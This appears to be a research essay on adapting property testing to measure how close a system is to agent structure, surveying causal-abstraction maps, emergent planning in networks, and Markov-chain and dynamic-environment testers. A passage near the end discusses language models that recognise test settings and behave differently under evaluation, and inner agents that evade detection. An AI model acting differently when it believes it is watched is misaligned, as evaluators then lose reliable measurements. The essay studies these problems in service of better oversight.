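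One response is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, the linear match improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as we would expect from a good measure. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't formalize the intuition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses linear maps and limits how much they can stretch the activations. However, small recurrent networks can store sequences in a form that no linear map separates, and a linear distance would wrongly place such a network far from the algorithm it runs. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that held a causal variable in non-linear form.

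Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem and are willing to say that the networks implement the algorithms in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child uses the natural algorithm to solve the pairs task with shapes and faces, we would expect the child to manage arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. A complicated map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

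They also compare the theorem to results like Richens and Everitt's, which infer an internal model from successful behaviour and likewise don't restrict how the model corresponds to the parts of the system. I think this makes those results weaker evidence of agent structure than they may appear, because you can find structure almost anywhere if you are free enough in choosing the correspondence.

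Testing on new cases seems to help. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match no longer held. But new examples of the same kind aren't enough, because the maps that matched random networks had already passed a test on inputs held back from training. A measure of distance to agent structure should therefore use some environments to fit the map and others, which differ in specified ways, to measure the failed swaps. This again requires choosing weights on histories, and the map still needs some limit. Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

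### Which programs belong in the reference set

Even with a good choice of maps, someone has to decide which algorithms count as agents. The entangled planner that Alex Flint proposed in the discussion of Wentworth's post is a useful test case because it plans with sampled world models but never stores an overall picture of the world.

Suppose the reference algorithm's variables are the data, an overall belief about the world, and a plan. Flint's planner has no part that corresponds to the overall belief, so we can't swap the belief between two runs. We could swap the data instead, because the data determines which models score well, but then any system that records its history would seem to have beliefs. If the reference algorithm's variables are instead a candidate model, its score, and the plan, each has a counterpart in Flint's planner and the swaps should work. The same program is therefore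 far from one description of an agent and at distance zero from another.

Which description to use depends on what we want to know. If we want to predict how the system will behave when its goal changes, Flint's planner belongs in the reference set. Given a new goal, it can score candidate models against the same data and gradually move to a new plan, much as an ordinary planner would, though with more computation. If we want to read or correct the system's beliefs, it doesn't belong, because no single place in it holds them. It would be sensible to declare two reference sets, one requiring only that the system use world models to plan and another requiring separate subsystems, and to report the distance to each.

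Efficiency may narrow the gap between the two sets. In another example from the same discussion, a computer sends out robots each day and copies the ones that collected the most resources. It is hard to say where this system's world model is, if it has one. The computer could work faster by training a predictor on the robots' video recordings and then searching for robot policies that the predictor rates highly. The predictor would then clearly be a world model, and the search would be a planning process. Separating the world model from planning can therefore save time, but nobody has proved that the most efficient systems must do so.

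### Planning found inside trained networks

Some trained networks appear to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get stuck. The designers gave it no world model or search procedure. It learned only from rewards, although its recurrent design lets it process the same position several times before each move.

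The researchers trained linear classifiers to read the network's plans from its activations. For each square, one classifier predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another did the same for box pushes. Each classifier had only 160 weights, from 32 activations per square and five possible answers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move. Adding the classifiers' weight vectors to the activations could also change the player's route. The researchers concluded that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

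In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a narrower kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model often represented possible final words for the second line before starting that line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word and inserted another, the model wrote a line ending with the inserted word in about 70% of the poems they tried. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they examined.

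Both studies used something close to a distance, though neither set out to measure one. In the poetry experiment, the reference algorithm chooses a final word and then writes towards it, and the share of failed interventions puts the model about 0.3 from that algorithm. The figure covers only poems and one kind of intervention, and the model's other abilities could work differently. The Sokoban study comes closer to agent structure, because the decoded plans include the effects of future moves on the boxes. Using only small linear classifiers also guards against the worst of the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. But the study didn't show that the network keeps its knowledge of how boxes move separate from its search for a solution, so the network may be closer to Flint's planner than to Wentworth's ideal.

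## How agents differ from graphs and functions

Graphs and functions are convenient to test. Renaming a graph's vertices doesn't change its properties, a tester can look at any pair of vertices in any order, and the graph stays the same during the test. Agents lack most of these conveniences. Variants of property testing can handle some of these differences, but not all.

### Which renamings preserve agency

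A few samples can reveal some properties that depend on every part of a large object, which Sudan (2010), in *Invariance in Property Testing*, attributes to symmetry. In the simplest case, an opinion poll, whether most voters prefer one candidate doesn't depend on which voter is which, so any random group of voters is as good as any other. A property that stays the same however the parts are reordered depends only on how often each value occurs. Goldreich stresses that property testing is mainly about other properties.

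Renaming the vertices of a graph can take any pair to any other, so no pair has a special role. If f is a linear function and L is a linear map, the function f(L(x)) is also linear.

This kind of symmetry can even supply robustness, which an approximate selection theorem needs. Sudan and Tali Kaufman studied properties of functions on vector spaces that survive adding two functions together and survive every affine map (a linear map followed by a shift). Suppose one check on k places characterises such a property once affine maps have moved it everywhere it can go. Then a tester that makes the check in one random position rejects an ε-far function with probability at least

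min(ε/2, 1/((2k + 1)(k − 1))).

For example, the parities and their negations satisfy f(x) + f(y) + f(z) + f(x + y + z) = 0, which can be checked by reading f at four places. For ε = 0.05, one random check detects an ε-far function with probability at least 0.025, so 80 random checks detect it with probability at least 0.86.

In the dense-graph model, a tester can check whether an edge joins two given vertices, and an n-vertex graph is ε-far from a property if giving it the property requires adding or removing at least εn² edges. In *A Combinatorial Characterization of the Testable Graph Properties*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues determined exactly which properties can be tested in this model with a number of queries that doesn't depend on n.

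Their answer depends on Szemerédi's regularity lemma. By this lemma, we can divide the vertices of any large graph into equal groups so that the edges between almost any two groups are spread about as evenly as in a random graph. The number of groups depends on the accuracy we want but not on the size of the graph. We can therefore describe the graph approximately with a short list of edge densities, one for each pair of groups.

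Alon and colleagues proved that a property is testable exactly when such a description is enough to tell whether a graph is close to the property or far from it. For example, if the description has three groups with many evenly spread edges between each pair, the graph contains many triangles and is far from triangle-free. Only finitely many descriptions matter at a given accuracy, so a tester can use Fischer and Newman's result to estimate the graph's distance from each one. *A Characterization of Testable Hypergraph Properties* (2017) extends the theorem to hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices.

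Sudan noted in 2010 that functions of many bits had no such characterisation. Symmetry alone isn't enough to make a property of these functions testable. Bhattacharyya, Grigorescu and Shapira, in *A Unified Framework for Testing Linear-Invariant Properties*, give the example of polynomials of degree at most log₂ q, where q grows more slowly than the number of input bits. Applying a linear map to the inputs keeps a polynomial in this class, but testing for the class takes at least on the order of q queries.

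One possible counterpart to vertex renaming for agents is to swap the labels 0 and 1 on an agent's observations at every step. A planner is still a planner after the swap, because one extra line of code can undo it. But this symmetry helps very little, because in the ten-step example it sorts the 2,046 histories into 1,023 pairs, so each history can stand in for only one other.

If we chose separately at each step whether to swap, we could rename any history to any other of the same length. But a planner that has to undo the swaps must store which steps have them, which takes up to one bit per step. Over a thousand steps, that could add 1,000 bits to a planner whose world model and goal take 200, so these renamings would take some planners out of a reference set with a cap on description length.

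Harwood and colleagues relabel the actions separately in each state, which can turn any memoryless policy into any other. Requiring the property to be unchanged by all such relabellings would make it trivial, because the reference set would contain either every memoryless policy or none.

A more promising idea is to rename parts of the policy and the environment together. An agent in a maze is still an agent if we rename every square. A tester could then treat the policy and environment together as a kind of graph, with states as vertices and transitions as arrows, though nobody seems to have studied agency in this form.

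Testable properties also tend to survive sampling. A random set of vertices from a bipartite graph, with the edges among them, forms a smaller bipartite graph. Sampling histories from an agent at random doesn't produce a smaller agent, because the histories needn't continue one another. To get one, we would have to keep everything that follows a single history. For example, a chess program's play after a given opening is still the play of a chess program. But a policy might pursue a different goal after each of 1,024 openings and look like an ordinary agent in each. Even for graphs, surviving sampling doesn't guarantee that a property is testable. Alon and colleagues constructed an untestable property for which samples from a graph close to having the property are usually about as close to it as the graph itself.

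No variant of property testing compensates for missing symmetry in general. A tester can work without symmetry if the reference set is small, which is why 466 histories were enough for 2^200 planners. But the number of queries then grows with the length of the agents' descriptions.

### One object, several representations

Goldreich points out in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* that the representation of an object affects both what a query reveals and how far apart two objects are. In the dense-graph model, for example, a tester for bipartiteness can pick a number of random vertices that depends only on ε, query every pair among them, and reject if they cannot be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Such a split exists exactly when there is no cycle of odd length. If an n-vertex graph is ε-far from bipartite, destroying all its odd cycles takes at least εn²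 edge removals, so odd cycles are common enough that even a small sample very probably contains one.

In the bounded-degree model, each vertex has at most d neighbours, and a query returns one neighbour of a given vertex. A graph with n vertices therefore has at most dn/2 edges, and it is far from bipartite if making it bipartite requires removing a fixed fraction of them. Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron proved in the late 1990s that testing bipartiteness in this model takes about √n queries.

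To see why, we can arrange an even number of vertices in a circle, give them random names, and join each to the next. If we then pair them all off at random and join each pair, the graph is almost certainly far from bipartite. If we instead pair only vertices an odd number of steps apart, the graph is bipartite, because we can put alternate vertices in opposite groups. A tester can distinguish the two graphs only once its queries have closed a cycle. Until then they reveal only branching paths, which are bipartite in either case. In a graph with a million vertices, 100 queries reveal at most 200 vertices, so each query has at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading back to one of them. The chance that any of the 100 closes a cycle is therefore at most about 2%. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only after about √n queries, or 1,000 here.

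The distance also depends on the model. This graph has 1.5 million edges, but its million vertices form about 500 billion pairs. Removing every edge would make the graph bipartite, and in the dense-graph model this would change only 0.0003% of the pairs. The graph is therefore extremely close to bipartite in that model, although it is far from bipartite in the other.

The same agent can similarly be represented as a policy, whose places are histories; a program, whose places are bits or weights; or a physical machine, whose places might be memory cells. Installing a 10,000-bit agent changes only about 0.0001% of a gigabyte of memory, so almost any computer is very close to an agent when represented as a machine. When represented as a policy, the same computer may be far from every agent, because installing the agent could change nearly everything the computer does.

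A measurement of how agent-like a system is therefore means little until someone specifies the representation. Theorems don't automatically carry over from one representation to another either. Sudan notes that symmetry seems to explain testability for dense graphs but not for bounded-degree ones.

Researchers in property testing handle this by studying each representation separately. They have also separated the choice of distance from the choice of queries. Goldreich mentions a model for general graphs in which a tester can ask both for a vertex's neighbours and whether an edge joins two vertices. We could do the same for agents, for example by defining distance through behaviour and letting the tester both run the system and read its weights. Nobody has yet proved bounds for such a tester.

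### One path through the tree of histories

A tester that can query any history has more access than most people get. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where researchers can run an expensive test on any patient in a database but can't find out whether that patient would still be ill at a different age. In the paper's model, a tester draws a large sample of inputs and then queries the function on only a few of them.

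A policy that acts whenever a sensor reading falls in one of at most d ranges rarely treats two very similar readings differently. The tester of Balcan and colleagues searches the sample for pairs of close readings, queries the policy on both, and rejects if the answers differ too often. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries, regardless of d or the distribution of the readings. A tester for a deployed system could similarly search the logs for informative histories and query the system only on those.

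A tester can do much less if it can't choose its queries. Blais and Yoshida (2016), in *A Characterization of Constant-Sample Testable Properties*, studied testers that see a function's value only at random places. They proved that a constant number of samples is enough only if, roughly, we can divide the places into a constant number of parts so that the property depends only on how often the function returns 1 in each part. For graphs, the only such properties are essentially those that depend on the total number of edges. Bipartiteness isn't one of them, and a small sample shows why. If we draw 100 random pairs from a million vertices, probably no two pairs will share a vertex, so we learn only how common edges are.

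The 466-history tester also uses only random samples, and it fits this theorem. Two histories belong to the same part if every planner in the reference set takes the same action after both. A policy is in the set exactly when there is a planner whose action it always takes in every part. There may be as many as 2^(2^200) parts, but this limit is constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the histories. If the agents' descriptions grew with the length of the histories, a fixed number of random log entries might no longer be enough.

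Testing a system that changes over time adds another restriction, because the tester can't go back to an earlier moment. *On Learning and Testing Dynamic Environments* (Goldreich and Ron, 2017) studies rows and grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. The tester knows the rule for these changes and must decide whether the cells follow it by looking at only a small share of them at each moment.

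For some rules, a tester that can't go back to earlier times needs many more queries. In one construction, a row of n cells first displays an encoded version of a string x. The cells then replace it with a second string y and one bit of x, whose position in x depends on y. A tester that could go back would read y and check that bit against the encoding, using on the order of log n queries when ε is fixed. A tester that can't go back learns which bit matters only after the encoding has been erased, and it needs at least on the order of n^c queries for some constant c > 0. A tester watching a robot study a map and later answer a question about one street would face the same problem if it hadn't copied the map.

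Other rules are easier to test. Goldreich and Ron test linear rules on a row of two-state cells with on the order of n^0.8/ε queries. For objects that move at a fixed speed and stop when they collide, the number of queries depends only on ε. *Testing Dynamic Environments* (Nakar and Ron, 2021) gives testers that use on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries for threshold rules, such as the rule that each cell takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours.

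Checking the majority rule at random cells and times isn't enough. If every cell is 0 for the first half of the time and 1 for the second half, the rule fails at only one moment, but about half of the values would have to change to satisfy it. Nakar and Ron use the fact that under this rule a cell that agrees with a neighbour never changes again. The tester can therefore look at evenly spaced cells early on, predict many later values from them, and check those predictions.

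These results may be more useful for testing world models than policies. If a planner simulates its world cell by cell and we can read the simulation, a similar test could check whether the simulation follows the world's rule. A policy that depends on its whole history doesn't fit this setting, because its next action isn't a function of a few neighbouring cells.

Research on Markov chains is closer to the problem of watching an agent that can't be reset. In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, as they do when a memoryless policy acts in a fully observed environment. In *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017) asked how long a tester has to watch one run to tell whether an unknown chain is identical to a known one or far from it. The tester can't choose the starting state or restart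 the chain.

Some differences between two Markov chains may never show up in a run. Daskalakis and colleagues give an example with seven states, four in a square and three in a triangle, with no way to move between the two shapes. A run that starts in the triangle will never reveal whether the chain can also move diagonally across the square. They therefore use a measure of difference that is zero when the two chains share an identical part that a run can't leave. Similarly, once a robot has gone through a one-way door, we can't observe how it would have behaved if it had stayed.

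Their chains are *symmetric*, meaning that moving from state A to state B is always as likely as moving from B to A. *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting* (Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett, 2019) removed the need to wait until the run has visited every state. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) dropped the symmetry assumption and used a stricter distance. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and n is the number of states.

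| Work | Assumption | Sufficient length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Both chains are symmetric | n/ε plus the expected time to reach the hardest state |
| Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett | Both chains are symmetric | n/ε⁴ |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich | The known chain eventually forgets its starting state | The larger of √n/ε² and the time it takes to forget, divided by the frequency of the rarest state |

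Symmetry is a poor assumption for agents. A symmetric chain in which every state is reachable from every other spends equal time in each state in the long run, whereas an agent in Wentworth's sense steers the world into a small region. *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (2023) extends the approach to chains that can favour some states but whose long-run behaviour looks the same in reverse. This condition still excludes, for example, a robot that repeats its tasks in a fixed order.

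Wolfer and Kontorovich's result applies to agents that influence which states occur, but their bound on the number of steps grows as the agent gets better at avoiding some states. Suppose a Markov chain has 10,000 states, ε is 0.1, and the starting state soon stops affecting where the chain is. If all states are equally common, the formula gives about 10⁸ steps, compared with 10¹⁰ for learning the whole chain. If the agent makes the rarest state occur only once in a billion steps, the formula gives 10¹³.

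These testers also rely on returning to the same states many times. If a policy depends on its whole history, each state of the chain is a history, and no history ever recurs. In the ten-step example, one run passes through 10 of the 2,046 histories. If the first observation is 0, we learn nothing from that run about the histories that start with 1. No known tester solves this problem for arbitrary policies that have long memories and can't be reset. The owner of a piece of software can usually avoid the problem by restoring a saved copy, but we can't do that with people, animals or companies.

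### Systems that change under test

A policy is a function of the whole history, so a system that learns can still be a fixed policy, with what it learns from included in that history. If the system learns during a test, the policy stays the same and the history grows in a way the tester can't undo. But we often want to know about the system as it was before the test, and then the queries may change the object we care about.

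*Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (2021) studies a model in which an adversary can erase up to t of the object's values after each query or, in another version, replace them with false ones.

The usual linearity test doesn't work in the erasure model, because the adversary can erase f(x + y) as soon as the tester has queried x and y. If the adversary can erase only one value per query (t = 1), the tester can avoid this problem by making its last query hard to predict. It queries 20 random inputs, picks ten of them at random, and checks whether their values add up to the value of f at their sum. There are 184,756 ways to pick the ten inputs, and the adversary can have erased at most 20 values by then. A function at distance ε from linear fails this check with probability at least ε, apart from a tiny correction for erasures.

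The number of queries needed varies a lot between properties. According to *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023), an early tester for quadratic functions used on the order of 1/ε queries when t was constant, but the number rose doubly exponentially with t. *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing* (2024) discusses properties that take few queries to test if all the erasures happen beforehand, but are impossible to test if they happen during the test. It also constructs properties that are easy to test when an adversary corrupts values during the test, but very hard when an adversary erases values beforehand.

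These models limit how many values change after each query, so none of them covers learning that exceeds the limit. One training step, or one sentence in a chatbot's memory, can alter a system's actions after every history. Freezing the weights and clearing the memory before each query avoids the problem, but the results then describe the system only as it was at that moment.

Language models raise a different problem, because they sometimes generate text during a test stating that it is a test, and they may act differently as a result. This doesn't require the policy to change, because a fixed policy can act differently after histories that look like tests than after histories that look like ordinary use.

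In that case the tester has used the wrong weights, and the measured distance can be off by up to the share of the weight that must move to turn the test histories into ordinary ones. If a model can tell the two kinds apart with accuracy a when each comes up half the time, that share is at least 2a − 1. At 80% accuracy the share is at least 0.6, so a measured distance of 0.01 can't guarantee a distance below 0.61 in ordinary use.

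Distribution-free testing handles this if the tester can sample histories from ordinary use, for example by replaying logs up to a random point and asking for the next action. If the replay is exact, nothing in the input shows that it is a test. Replay works for single actions but not for long exchanges, because the tester has to simulate how the world would have responded to the model's reply.

### Where the system ends

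A graph comes with its vertices specified, but before testing an agent we have to decide which part of the world counts as the agent. Someone who relies on a notebook of directions may navigate well with it and badly without it. If we count the notebook as part of the agent, reading it is part of the agent's thinking; otherwise, the words on the page are observations. Moving the boundary between agent and world therefore changes the histories, the policy and the distance to any reference set.

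Searching over boundaries takes fewer samples than one might expect. Suppose a machine has 300 parts, each sample shows everything that passes between them at a random moment, and we have fixed how to read those signals as histories and actions. There are 2^300 ways to choose which parts belong to the agent, and with 2^200 planners this gives 2^500 combinations to check. By the earlier calculation,

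m ≥ (500 ln 2 + ln 3)/0.3,

or 1,159 samples, is enough to reject a machine with probability at least 2/3 if every possible subsystem is 0.3-far from every planner. Actually checking the combinations is infeasible, as it was for the planners alone.

A positive result is harder to interpret. Almost every machine has some part as simple as a wire stuck at 1, and that part matches a planner that always takes action 1. Excluding constant policies would still leave thermostats and other simple mechanisms that happen to match some planner.

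Graph testing has a partial counterpart to this search. Alon and colleagues mention that testers can check whether a graph has a large *clique*, a set of vertices all joined to one another, without knowing in advance where it is. The test is meaningful if the clique must contain a fixed fraction of the vertices. But a clique of 1,000 vertices in a graph of a million involves only about one in a million of the pairs, so every graph is at most that far from having one. A small agent in a large system might be just as hard to notice.

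A system may also contain several agents. A company employs many people, and a trained network might contain a planner that runs only in rare situations. A theorem that infers agent structure from performance could attribute an inner agent's contribution to the whole system. It couldn't detect an inner agent that didn't affect performance during the measured steps.

No variant of property testing provides a way to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Wentworth's definition of a search process may be a reasonable starting point, because it identifies a subsystem by what crosses its boundary. A tester could look for boundaries that only problems and plans cross, but someone would first have to define which signals count as problems and plans.
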